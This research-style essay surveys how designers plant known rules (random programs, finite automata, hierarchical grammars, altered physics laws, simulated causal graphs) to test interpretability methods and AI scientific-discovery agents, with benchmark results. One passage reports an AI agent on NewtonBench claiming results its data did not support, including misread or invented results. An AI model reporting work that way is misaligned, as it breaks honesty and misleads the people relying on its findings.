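The method worked mainly on networks that could handle inputs longer than those in their training. Huang and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 150. Networks for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) handled the longer sequences. The method recovered programs from the networks for the eight tasks and for nine of the languages. It failed on networks that could not handle the longer sequences.

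This fits an earlier conjecture, which *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) helped to develop, that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. Huang and colleagues conclude that the other networks probably rely on rules of thumb that have no short program. That is plausible, but their method also failed on five languages where the networks did generalise, so a failure doesn't prove that there was no program to find.

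The results suggest that a realistic planted program should be short and work on inputs of any length. It may also need uneven weights, because some networks that tracked nested brackets weighted opening and closing brackets differently, whereas a person would probably have counted them equally.

A network's program can also differ from the obvious handwritten one. Lindner and colleagues' sorting program counts how many numbers are smaller than each number, then uses that count as the number's position in the sorted list. The program that Huang and colleagues recovered repeatedly writes the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote. Part of the difference comes from the task, since the first model outputs the whole list at once and the second writes one number at a time. Language models also write one token at a time, so the second program may be more realistic to plant.

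Random programs might also resemble those that transformers learn in training, but their shortness doesn't establish this. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) cautions that a transformer may not easily learn a task even if a short RASP program can solve it. A designer could check by training an ordinary transformer on a random program's inputs and outputs, then decompiling the transformer. If the recovered program resembled the original, that would suggest a transformer can learn the original through training alone.

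If designers chose only lifelike programs, analysts could again guess some of them. For copying a string with no repeated tokens, Huang and colleagues recovered a mechanism that finds the last token it wrote in the original string and outputs the one after it. Interpretability researchers have long known this mechanism as an induction head, and a language model could easily name it. But for copying strings that may repeat single tokens but never a pair of adjacent tokens, they recovered two different programs from trained networks. One combines information about three neighbouring tokens at each position, while the other relies entirely on attention. If a designer planted one of these two at random, the program would be one that an ordinary network can learn, and the analyst could not work out which one it was from the task alone.

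## Random grammars and automata

Random choices can produce a structured rule if each choice applies to many cases. Finite automata and grammars are among the simplest rules of this kind.

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a few states it is in. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Each state has a label, accept or reject, and the automaton's verdict on a string is the label of the state in which it ends. The strings it accepts make up its language. This automaton reads a's and b's and starts in state 1:

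| State | Next state after a | Next state after b | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | accept |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | accept |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | reject |

The string abab takes the automaton through states 2, 1, 2 and 1, so it accepts. The string baa takes it through 1, 2 and 3, so it rejects, and no later symbol can get it out of state 3. The rule is "no two a's in a row". These nine entries are enough to classify strings of any length, whereas a lookup table would need 1,023 entries just for strings of up to nine symbols.

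A grammar describes a language with rules for producing strings instead of checking them. This one produces the same language:

```
S → aT  or  bS  or  nothing
T → bS  or  nothing
```

One possible derivation is S, aT, abS, abaT, aba. Some grammars produce languages that no finite automaton can check, such as brackets nested to any depth, because an automaton with a fixed number of states can track nesting only to a limited depth.

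### How filtering changes the best guess

In an automaton with three states, two symbols and a fixed starting state, each of the six transitions has three possible destinations, and each state has one of two labels. That makes 3⁶ × 2³ = 5,832 possible machines, so specifying one takes about 12.5 bits.

Many of these machines are useless as planted rules because they accept every string or none. A quarter of all the machines do so because their three states have the same label, and others because they can never reach a state with a different label. Together these make up 2,376 machines, or 41%. An analyst who always guessed "accepts everything" would be right for one machine in five.

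Designers therefore have to filter, and the choice of filter changes the best blind guess:

| The designer keeps | Machines | Best blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| every machine | 5,832 | 20.4% |
| those that accept some strings and reject others | 3,456 | 2.7% |
| those whose language needs all three states | 2,056 | 0.1% |

After the second filter, the best guess is a near-trivial rule such as "accepts everything except the empty string", which 92 of the remaining machines compute. After the third, each of 1,028 languages appears exactly twice, because swapping the names of states 2 and 3 gives a different machine that accepts the same language.

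A filter can also introduce bias. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, drew random automata with three states and three symbols and asked language models to complete strings so that the automaton would accept them. They discarded automata for which they could not easily find accepted strings, which favoured those with two accepting states over those with one. As a result, a random completion worked 53.3% of the time instead of 50%. They found this small bias by measuring a random baseline.

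### Extracting an automaton from a network

Before developing the RASP language, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, worked out how to recover an automaton from a recurrent network. Such a network reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector. Their method uses L*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton by questioning a teacher. Here the network is the teacher:

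1. L* picks strings, and the network classifies them.
2. Once the answers fit together, L* proposes the smallest automaton consistent with them.
3. The teacher should now confirm the proposal or supply a string on which it is wrong. A network can't do this directly, so the researchers build a second, cruder automaton by grouping similar state vectors together.
4. If the two automata disagree about a string, the network classifies it. Either the proposal was wrong and L* corrects it, or the grouping was too coarse and the researchers' program splits a group.
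5. The process stops when the two automata agree or time runs out.

Weiss and colleagues trained networks on 54 randomly generated languages and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. The extraction method, L*, recovered the exact target language in 36 cases. The larger targets had ten states and three symbols, which allows about 10³³ possible machines, far too many to find the right one by guessing. However, the test suits L*, because the method outputs only automata and favors small ones, and the generator produced only small automata.

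Most of the method relies on the network's answers, and only the grouping step uses its internal state vectors. To see how much that step contributed, Weiss and colleagues replaced it with a search through random strings. They tried both versions on networks trained to recognise balanced brackets among ordinary letters. For one network, the full method's automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings and handled brackets nested eight deep. The automaton from random search agreed on 87% and handled brackets nested two deep. The state vectors clearly helped, but random search is a weak baseline because random strings rarely contain deeply nested brackets. A search that tried longer and longer nests might have done much better without using the state vectors.

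The method also exposed networks that had learned the wrong rule. One network, trained to recognize a simple pattern for email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly but wrongly accepted "25.net". Weiss and colleagues found such cases "annoyingly frequent". The planted rule is then an unreliable answer key, as it is for a network trained on only half of a random table.

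The same problem occurred in transformers. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extracted small automata that faithfully described transformers that had learned the target language. But it also found that a common accuracy measure could give a perfect score to a transformer that had learned a different language.

Transformers lack a state vector that changes with each symbol, since they process the whole string at once. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) use the network's final summary of each string as a substitute. They acknowledge that the resulting state changes are a simulation and don't describe how the transformer works.

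Later work has extended extraction to sequences of numbers. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) and *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (2025) both rely heavily on variants of the Tomita grammars, seven small languages that researchers have used since 1982. A language model acting as the analyst could probably list all seven.

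### Predicting the next symbol without knowing the machine

Researchers also use random automata to test in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new pattern from examples in its input. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this called RegBench. Its generator gives each automaton four to 12 states and four to 18 symbols. Each state has one to four outgoing transitions, with random symbols and destinations, and forbids every other symbol. All permitted symbols are equally likely. A network sees 10 to 20 strings from one automaton and predicts each next symbol. The test automata are different from those used in training.

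Transformers did better than the other types of network, and the researchers wanted to know how. In one transformer they found a version of the induction head that matches the last two symbols instead of one. This head did not seem to favour places where the automaton had been in the same state, though one might expect it to if the network were working out the automaton.

Akyürek and colleagues found that a large transformer's predictions were closer to those of a 3-gram model, which just counts what followed the last two symbols earlier in the input, than to those of a method that tries to infer the automaton. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as half the sum of their absolute differences, so that 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The transformer's predictions were at a distance of 0.21 from the 3-gram model's, 0.31 from the inference method's, and 0.36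 from the true probabilities. These figures cover only the first 100 symbols, when even an ideal learner would be unsure of the language, so some distance from the true probabilities was unavoidable. That uncertainty doesn't explain why the transformer was closer to the 3-gram model than to the inference method.

RegBench's generator makes short fragments of a string unusually informative about the automaton's state. An average RegBench automaton has about eight states, 11 symbols and 20 transitions. It has about 50 two-step paths and 121 possible pairs of symbols, so a pair that occurs in a string will often belong to only one path and identify the current state. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to tell whether two positions came from the same state of the automaton, and the probes worked better on transformers than on other networks. But because recent symbols often identify the state,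 a network that recorded only those symbols could pass this test too.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses RegBench and reports that transformers that gained layers during training, or reused the same layers several times, predicted new languages more accurately than a standard transformer. The improvement could come from inferring automata or from counting fragments more efficiently.

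In some automata, fragments are much less helpful. One of Gupta and colleagues' examples treats a, b and c as 0, 1 and 2, and outputs 1 whenever the running total is divisible by 3. An analyst who always predicts 0 is right two-thirds of the time. Two local rules improve on this: an a never changes the output, and a b or c after an output of 1 always gives 0. These rules settle 5/9 of cases and leave a 50% chance of guessing correctly in the rest, so accuracy rises to 7/9 (78%). To do better, the analyst has to keep track of the total.

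Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, found both local rules but never the sum. It got 93.5% of the easy cases right and 43.8% of the others. Across 1,000 attempts, its reasoning never contained the word "sum" or any word containing "mod". The prompt had even given the number of states, describing them as three rooms with connecting portals.

Across all the random automata in this task, the 4-gram model averaged 91.1%. Without a description of how the sequences arose, the best language model scored 88.7% and GPT-5 scored 83.6%. When the prompt explained that a three-state automaton had produced the outputs, GPT-5's score rose to 96.7%, matching a program that checks every possible automaton. This result comes from only 30 automata, but the increase is large. GPT-5 could evidently solve the problem once it was told what kind of rule to look for, so a test that doesn't describe the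 generator partly measures whether the analyst thinks of automata.

### People learning artificial grammars

Psychologists had faced the same question by 1967, when A. S. Reber published an experiment in which people studied letter strings from an invented grammar that they couldn't have known beforehand. According to *Chunking or not chunking?*, participants in the usual version first memorise strings without being told that there are rules. They then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, and usually do better than chance although they can't say much about the rules.

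Reber concluded that people can learn the structure of a grammar unconsciously. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, describes a later experiment in which participants were right 65% of the time even when they said they were literally guessing. Such results leave little doubt that people learn something, though what they learn may not be the grammar.

The rival explanation is that they remember fragments. The survey gives xmxrttvtm and vtvtm as strings from one grammar. Every adjacent pair in the second (vt, tv and tm) also occurs in the first. Someone who had seen only the first string and remembered its pairs could accept the second as familiar without knowing any rule.

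*Chunking or not chunking?* reports that most studies of its time favoured fragments. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* says that both sides have produced credible demonstrations, but that grammars of Reber's type can hardly settle the matter because permitted fragments capture most of their structure. Researchers have therefore turned to rules such as symmetry, which involve relations between distant letters. *Two types of motifs enhance human recall and generalization of long sequences* adds that learning which item tends to follow which cannot alone account for how people recall sequences and transfer what they have learned to new ones. People may well learn both fragments and some abstract patterns.

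Like Reber's participants, an analyst may predict a network's outputs on held-out strings with high accuracy without grasping the rule. A tester can check for this by choosing strings on which recognizing fragments doesn't help. For example, an automaton that accepts strings in which the number of a's is divisible by three accepts aaa and rejects aaaa, although the only pair of adjacent letters in either string is aa.

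The tester can also ask for the automaton itself. Finite automata, unlike programs in general, can be compared exactly. The tester runs both automata at once and checks every reachable pair of states for one where the labels differ. Two three-state machines have at most nine such pairs. This check determines whether the recovered rule is right on all strings, without sampling.

### Random rules at several levels

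The states of a random automaton don't build on each other in any particular order, whereas images and sentences have parts made of smaller parts. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, designed the Random Hierarchy Model to imitate this. It is a kind of grammar with a fixed number of levels. The designer chooses how many classes there are, then draws the rules like this:

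1. Give each class m different expansions, each a sequence of s high-level features.
2. Give each high-level feature m expansions into s features of the next level down.
3. Repeat until there are L levels of rules. The bottom features are the network's input.
4. Choose all expansions at random, but never give the same one to two different features on the same level.

A small case with m = 2, s = 2 and L = 2 might come out as follows:

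```
Class 1 → PQ or RR        P → ab or ca
Class 2 → QP or PR        Q → bb or ac
                          R → cb or ba
```

To produce an example of class 1, the generator might pick PQ, then ca for P and bb for Q, giving cabb. The network receives cabb and must output "class 1". The pairs ab and ca are synonyms, because both stand for P. This pairing is arbitrary, but knowing it is useful wherever P occurs. A learner that knows all the synonyms can replace each pair with one letter, which halves the length of the input, and then do the same at the next level.

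As the grammar grows, the list of every input's class quickly becomes much longer than the rules that generate it. Consider a grammar with eight classes and three levels of eight features each, where every class or feature above the lowest level can expand into any of eight pairs of features on the level below. It has 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Listing their classes takes about 50 million bits, while the rules take at most about 520, which is still far too many to guess.

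Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on such tasks and recorded how many examples they needed to bring the test error below a tenth of what random guessing would give. For deep networks the number was close to

P* ≈ n_c × mᴸ

where n_c is the number of classes. In the example above this comes to 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or about one input in 4,000. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

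The formula arises because the random rules make each low-level pair slightly more common in some classes than in others, and synonyms share the same pattern. If v is the number of features per level, the relative size of these differences is about 1/√(mᴸ/(mv)). With P training examples, random variation in the counts is about 1/√(P/(n_c·mv)). The differences become detectable once they are as large as this variation, at P = n_c·mᴸ.

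To test whether the networks had learned the hidden levels, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced the groups of features at a given level with random synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. They divided this change by the typical difference in activity between two unrelated inputs, so a layer unaffected by the swap scores zero. Swaps at the lowest level had little effect from the second layer on, swaps one level up had little effect from the third layer on, and so on. Across many settings, this insensitivity appeared at the same number of training examples as good test accuracy.

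This is good evidence that the layers follow the planted hierarchy, but the researchers chose the swaps using the rules they had drawn. An analyst without those rules would have to discover the synonyms, perhaps by feeding in all 64 possible pairs and grouping those that produce similar responses in the second layer. This would be a demanding interpretability test with an exact answer. The tester would have to limit how many labelled examples the analyst sees, because Cagnetta and colleagues found that clustering can identify the lowest-level synonyms from about √n_c × mᴸ examples, or roughly 1,450 here.

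They also arranged the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class, which removed the clue that fragments provide. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Parity is the smallest case of this arrangement. A designer who wants to stop analysts from relying on fragments alone may therefore end up with a rule that a network can't learn through ordinary training.

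The problem also arises with rules from real software. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained agents by reward on tasks with a hidden automaton, and some of these automata came from working checksum rules. The one for product barcode digits had 20 states. A probe found no sign of the hidden state in the trained agent, although a separate check showed that the rule was learnable from enough samples. In these checksum automata, each symbol sends different states to different states, so knowing only the most recent symbols never narrows down the current state. Randomly drawn automata rarely have this property. With three states and two symbols, only 36 of the 729 possible transition tables have it, and the share shrinks quickly as states are added.

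With extra training signals, the agent reached the best possible performance on another checksum-like rule, divisibility by seven. One of these signals used information that the agent would not normally have. A designer could use similar help to train networks to implement difficult automata, but if that help included the automata's hidden states, those states might be easier to find than in a network that had learned the rule unaided.

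## Familiar scientific laws with altered terms

Random automata have a precise structure, but they look nothing like physics or chemistry. To make a planted rule more scientific, a designer can change part of a real law and keep its familiar variables and units. The benchmarks that do this test AI agents, which choose input values for a simulator, see the results and write down a formula, but never look inside a neural network. The same method of altering laws could be used to test interpretability, because someone could train a network on the outputs of an altered law and ask an analyst to recover the law from the network.

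### Gravity with a different exponent

NewtonBench, a benchmark by Zheng, Tam and colleagues, alters laws from 12 areas of physics. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, give this example:

```
Newton's law:   F = G m₁m₂ / r²
Altered law:    F = G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5
```

The inputs are still two masses and a distance, and the output is still a force. The new constant G′ has different units from G so that the equation's units still match. An agent that assumed Newton's law and ran only one experiment would not detect the change, because some value of G fits any single measurement. A second experiment at twice the distance would reveal it, because Newton's law predicts a quarter of the original force, while the altered law gives just over a third.

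In each of 12 areas, the benchmark has three levels of equation difficulty, with three altered laws at each level. Each law appears in three settings, which are on its own, in a simple system and in a complex system. In the systems, the agent has to work out the law from the behaviour of the whole system. This makes 12 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 tasks, the total that *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) gives.

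*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that agents don't have to find out which variables matter, because each task supplies them. In that paper's scoring, a language model judges whether the agent's formula is equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants. For the altered law of gravity, an agent would need to find the exponent 1.5 but not the value of G′.

In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents record each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and check that record before giving a final answer. On NewtonBench, this improved accuracy by up to 19.9% over the best alternative method, a relative gain about the same as going from 50% to 60%.

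Yu and colleagues also sorted one model's failures on altered laws. In about a quarter of these failures, the agent, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, kept a hypothesis (not necessarily the textbook law) even after recognising evidence against it. More often, it made claims that its own data didn't support, for instance by misreading or inventing results.

### The same simulator with and without the alteration

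A score on altered laws is hard to interpret without a score on the original laws. In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built two versions of each simulator, one with an original law and one with an altered law. Both versions have the same inputs, input ranges and outputs. Twenty of the laws are historical, such as Ohm's law and Kepler's third law. Another 24 come from papers that appeared between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the tested models' reported knowledge cutoffs.

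One historical law gives the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth. For small swings, this depends on the pendulum's length L but not on the mass m of its bob. One of the changes that Zhao and colleagues list makes mass matter:

```
Original:   T = 2.006 s × (L / 1 m)^0.5
Altered:    T = 2.006 s × (L / 1 m)^0.5 × (m / 0.2 kg)^0.25
```

With this change, the heaviest bob allowed (1 kg) takes about 2.1 times as long to swing as the lightest (0.05 kg). The list also includes another nonlinear change and an interaction between length and mass.

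The agents worked under three protocols. In the prior-only protocol, they received the task description but no observations. In the fixed protocol, they also received observations chosen by the designers (four in the main results). In the adaptive protocol, they chose their own experiments one at a time and stopped once they were confident enough in a hypothesis. The agents were always warned that the simulated world might differ from familiar laws.

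Zhao and colleagues scored the answers against two standards. An answer met the weak standard if all its predictions for hidden inputs were within a set tolerance. It met the strict standard if its formula also matched the hidden law exactly. Each of nine models attempted every law three times, for a total of 60 attempts per model on the historical laws.

With fixed observations, Zhao and colleagues report an average strict success of 58.6% on the original historical laws and zero on the altered ones. The first figure doesn't match their own table of results, where the nine models average 52.4%. The averages below, in per cent, use the scores in that table:

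| Protocol | Original, strict | Original, weak | Altered, strict | Altered, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-only | 30.0 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, four observations | 52.4 | 83.5 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| Adaptive | 39.8 | 65.6 | 0.2 | 36.1 |

Without any observations, the models guessed the exact original law in 13.3% to 36.7% of prior-only attempts, depending on the model. None of the 540 prior-only attempts on altered laws met even the weak standard, although the models had been told that the law might have changed.

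The baseline without observations accounts for more than half of the fixed score of 52.4% on original laws, so the four observations added about 22 points. On altered laws, the observations added nothing by the strict standard and nearly 14 points by the weak one.

### Did the agents refuse to give up the familiar law?

An altered law gives the agent a misleading prior, so a low score could mean that the agent relied on the textbook law instead of its own data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar priors may keep models from accepting altered laws, but their results for the strongest models don't fit this explanation well.

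When GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, chose its own experiments on altered historical laws, it met the weak standard by predicting the altered world accurately in 57 of 60 attempts (95%). It met the strict standard, which requires the exact formula, only once (1.7%). Zhao and colleagues checked that every original law fails the prediction test in its altered world, so Astra can't have relied on the original laws in those 57 attempts. It evidently found other formulas that fitted. Zhao and colleagues observe that powerful models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a formula with a physical rationale.

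On the original historical laws, Astra wrote the exact formula in 63.3% of adaptive attempts. It had probably seen those formulas many times in training and needed only enough data to recognise which one applied. Much of the gap in strict scores may therefore exist because memory helps on original laws, not because it hurts on altered ones.

SciGame includes an easier task that tests stubbornness more directly. The agent receives both laws in one formula,

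(1 − s) × original law + s × altered law

and has to work out whether s is 0 or 1. Without observations, GPT-5.6 Sol met the weak standard in every original world and in 1.7% of altered ones. It almost always bet on the familiar law, and averaged over both worlds it did about as well as tossing a coin. With four observations, it met the weak standard every time in both. GPT-5.5 and Astra did too. Four observations were plenty to overcome the false expectation once the correct alternative was on the list.

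Weaker models did worse on altered laws even with the list. DeepSeek-V4 Flash met the weak standard in 96.7% of original worlds and 58.3% of altered ones. Expecting the original law may well have hurt these models, though the altered formulas may also have been harder for them to work with.

The agents' explanations did not reliably show whether they had found the law. On altered versions of the recent laws, GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations scored an average of 0.815 out of 1 when it chose its own experiments, but only 5.6% of its attempts produced accurate predictions and 1.4% produced the exact formula. An interpretability test that scored only the analyst's description could mislead in the same way.

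### Recovering the published part of a law but not the new part

Huang and colleagues built SciLaws-Bench from 118 problems in current research instead of textbook laws. The agent usually has to find something added to a published formula. For example, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake gains a term for the energy that rock absorbs as the waves travel.

Several agents proposed variants of each formula, and a judge chose among those that passed checks on fit and scientific validity, favouring simple and physically plausible ones. Huang and colleagues then built a simulator for the chosen law and added noise based on how real measurements scatter around that law. The tested models started with no data and could request up to ten batches of experiments.

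Choosing plausible variants makes the laws more realistic but also easier to guess. A seismologist asked to name a term missing from a formula for ground shaking might well suggest absorption.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the models could recall the published formulas. They gave each model the names, units and typical ranges of the variables, but no data, and asked for the standard formula five times. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of the answers matched the published form. All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 problems, and no model recalled it for 46. This test gives a prior-only baseline for the published form but not for the hidden law, because the models weren't asked to guess what the designers had added.

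The Beer–Lambert law was one of the 11 formulas that every model recalled. It states that a solution's absorbance, a measure of how much light it absorbs, is proportional to the concentration of the absorbing substance and to the distance the light travels through the solution. After experimenting on the altered version, all 14 models recovered this published form, but none recovered the full hidden law. A test that gave full marks for the familiar part would have counted all 14 as successes. The paper does not print the altered law, so it's hard to tell whether the models missed an obvious new term or one whose effect was almost lost in the noise.

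On average across all models, the published form appeared in 92% of attempts on the best-known formulas and 61% of attempts on formulas that no model had recalled. The recovery rate for the full hidden law was 12% to 13% regardless of how well the models knew the formula. If a false expectation were the main obstacle, recovery should have been lowest for the best-known formulas.

The flat average could still hide some harm from familiarity. Once models had the published form, they found the rest of the formula about one time in seven for the best-known formulas and one time in five for those they did not recall. Familiarity may have made them stop looking too soon, but the added terms also differed from problem to problem, and 11 problems are too few to average out those differences.

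Some models did much better than average. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the full laws, including 39% of those built on formulas that no model had recalled. Finding unfamiliar structure therefore doesn't seem to depend on knowing the published formula beforehand.

One of Huang and colleagues' examples also shows how strict the exact-form standard is. The hidden law for the rise of atmospheric carbon dioxide was an exponential plus a constant. GPT-5.5 fitted an exponential, then submitted a quadratic that also tracked the data. It received 0.25 out of 1 for getting the trend but not the law. The two curves can be hard to tell apart over the 68 years of data, but they would give very different forecasts for the distant future.

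### Hiding the names instead

PhysGym, by Chen, Piękos and colleagues, keeps the law unchanged and hides the names and descriptions of the variables. An agent studying gravity might see only x₁, x₂, x₃ and y. It would have less reason to expect an inverse-square law, but no reason to expect a different law instead.

Hiding the variables' names doesn't remove an agent's prior knowledge of the law. An agent that finds that y falls to a quarter when x₃ doubles may think of gravity and guess that y is proportional to the other two inputs. If it thinks of the force between electric charges, it will still get the right form, because the two laws have the same form. Altering a law makes this kind of recognition fail, even when the agent can see the real names.

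Hiding the inputs' names also removes useful information. A scientist normally knows which input is a mass and which is a distance, and uses their units to rule out formulas. This information still holds in an altered law, where only the expected formula is wrong.

### Unfamiliar, or just harder to fit?

Altered laws may be harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity. For the pendulum, an agent that knows the original formula has to find only one constant. If the altered law includes every change Zhao and colleagues list, the agent has to find a constant, an exponent for length, an exponent for mass and the strength of the interaction. Four observations could at best determine those four numbers, leaving none to check whether the formula has the right form.

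The altered historical laws probably combine the changes. Each law has only one altered version, and a single changed exponent would be easy to find by experiment. But Astra, with no limit on experiments, wrote an exact formula in only one of 60 attempts.

The recent laws give clearer evidence. One of them is a straight line that relates pressure to the temperature at which davemaoite, a mineral deep inside the Earth, changes its crystal structure:

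T = 533 + 2.4 P

The altered version replaces P with a curve that equals P only at the two ends of its range. Two exact observations are enough to determine the original line, but determining the curve takes at least three, and an agent that measured only the endpoints would see no difference. Across the recent laws, successful adaptive attempts mostly took 3 to 6 experiments on the originals and 9 to 64 on the altered versions.

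Astra also did better with more data. On altered recent laws, it met the weak standard in 41.7% of attempts with four fixed observations and 65.3% with eight, so part of the low score with four was due to a shortage of data.

No model wrote an exact recent law without observations, so memory of the originals gave little direct help with exact formulas. With four observations, the models' strict scores averaged about 17% on the originals and 9% on the altered versions. When Astra chose its own experiments, it scored 19.4% on the originals and 16.7% on the altered versions, a much smaller gap than on the historical laws, where it scored 63.3% and 1.7%. Familiarity with the originals may explain the larger gap, but the historical alterations may also have been more complicated, because Zhao and colleagues altered the two collections in different ways.

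Neither SciGame nor SciLaws-Bench reports matching original and altered laws for complexity. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) limits the difference between original and altered laws by changing only one physical law in each of 14 simulated scenes. It compares all 14 with a single ordinary scene, in which three balls move and collide in a room. This scene can't match every altered scene in difficulty.

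A designer could match complexity exactly by swapping formulas between laws. For example, Torricelli's law gives the speed v at which water leaves a hole, based on the height h of the water above it. Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period P from the size of its orbit, a. In SciGame, each of these laws has one input that matters and one that doesn't. Swapping their exponents gives:

```
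Familiar:   v ∝ h^0.5     P ∝ a^1.5
Swapped:    v ∝ h^1.5     P ∝ a^0.5
```

The same two formulas appear in both rows, so neither row is longer or needs more data, provided that the inputs cover the same relative ranges and the measurements are equally precise. The designer would do this for many pairs of laws and add a third version of each formula with neutral names such as x and y. The differences in average score would then measure two separate effects:

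```
Help from a correct expectation  =  familiar score − neutral score
Harm from a false expectation    =  neutral score − swapped score
```

If agents scored about the same on the swapped and neutral versions, misleading priors would have little effect on scores, and the low scores on existing benchmarks would have to come mostly from harder formulas. If agents scored much lower on the swapped version, misleading priors would be the cause. Agents might still recognise some formulas under neutral names, so a program that fits equations without any knowledge of physics should be run on the same test as a check. It should do equally well on all three versions.

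Reversing a relationship is another way to make it unfamiliar without making it longer. The benchmark iNatDisco does this with ecological patterns.

### Why start from a real law?

Altered laws are closer to what people hope to learn from capable models than random decision trees or programs are, because those combine their parts arbitrarily. An altered law of gravity is still a single short formula of the kind scientists use, relating masses and distance to a force for any values of the inputs.

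Having agents learn altered laws is also realistic, because new scientific findings often correct or extend a trusted formula, as the absorption term extends the formula for ground shaking. If a capable model had learned such a correction, people inspecting it would expect the old formula and could easily stop once they found it. It is therefore worth testing how well agents resist a false expectation, but the test should measure this separately from their ability to find a new formula.

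A designer who uses an altered law to test interpretability would also have to decide what counts as the right answer. Like Astra, a network trained on the altered law of gravity might learn a different formula that gives nearly the same outputs over its training range. The planted law would then be an unreliable standard for grading explanations of the network. The designer could look for such cases by testing the network outside that range, where the two formulas' outputs are more likely to differ.

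## Generated worlds with hidden dynamics

A designer can generate a whole world instead of altering one law in a familiar one. This means generating its objects, how one state leads to the next, what counts as success, and which quantities cause which others. Nobody could guess all of that in advance. But many random draws can together produce a regularity the designer didn't intend, and an analyst who notices it may find the hidden structure without the reasoning the test was meant to require.

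### Sorting causes from effects by variance

A clear example comes from causal discovery, in which an algorithm has to work out from measurements of several variables which ones cause which. People rarely know the true causes behind real data, so researchers often test these algorithms on simulated data. A generator randomly chooses which variables directly cause which, a weight for each causal link, and an amount of noise for each variable. Each variable then equals the weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise.

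Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that variance tends to rise along the causal order in such simulations, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds some of its own. Take a chain of three variables, where each noise term is independent and has a variance of 1:

```
A = noise
B = 1 × A + noise
C = 2 × B + noise
```

Multiplying a variable by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent terms add up:

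```
Var(A) = 1
Var(B) = 1² × 1 + 1 = 2
Var(C) = 2² × 2 + 1 = 9
```

Sorting the variables from smallest to largest variance gives A, B, C, which is the causal order. Reisach and colleagues measure the strength of this pattern with varsortability, the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. The chain has three causal paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C through B), and variance rises along all of them, so its varsortability is 1. If variance were unrelated to the causal order, varsortability would average about 0.5.

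Researchers commonly draw weights between 0.5 and 2, with either sign. Two-thirds of these weights exceed 1 in absolute value, which is enough to make the variance grow from cause to effect unless other causal paths interfere. In Reisach and colleagues' simulations, varsortability averaged more than 0.94.

They then wrote a deliberately simple algorithm that sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it, and drops the weak links. On simulated graphs with 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms.

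Neither of those algorithms explicitly sorts by variance. Reisach and colleagues offer a partly conjectural explanation: both are designed to reduce squared prediction error, and errors on high-variance variables contribute most to it. When such an algorithm has to drop one of two opposite arrows to avoid a loop, it tends to keep the one pointing to the variable with more variance. An algorithm can therefore use a regularity that its designers didn't notice.

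The pattern depends on the units of measurement. Recording A in millimetres instead of metres would multiply its variance by a million and put it last in the order, though A would still cause B. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability was only 0.57, and most of the algorithms did about as well as one that put the variables in random order.

### What standardization leaves behind

An obvious remedy is to standardize the data by rescaling every variable to a variance of 1. Sorting by variance then does no better than chance. NOTEARS and other methods based on squared error also did far worse on standardized data. Kaiser and Sipos independently reported NOTEARS's drop in performance in 2021.

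Standardizing doesn't remove every clue, however. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.94 between B and C, and rescaling doesn't change either number. Correlations tend to rise along a chain because the inherited variation grows while the new noise stays about the same size. Reisach and colleagues tried a rule that guesses the direction in which the correlations rise. With weights between 0.5 and 2, it chose between a chain and its reverse with these accuracies:

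| Variables in the chain | Variance, raw data | Correlations, standardized data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.5% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 97.0% |

The clue was much weaker when the weights lay between 0.1 and 0.9. The correlation rule was then right about 56% of the time for both three-variable and ten-variable chains.

A chain running the other way can produce exactly the same correlations if its weights and noise are suitable, so correlations alone shouldn't reveal the direction. The rule works only because the generator rarely draws the values that the reversed chain would need. If all the noise in our example had a variance of 1 and no weight exceeded 2, the first correlation in a reversed chain could be at most 0.89. An analyst who knew these limits could rule out that direction, because the observed correlation is 0.94.

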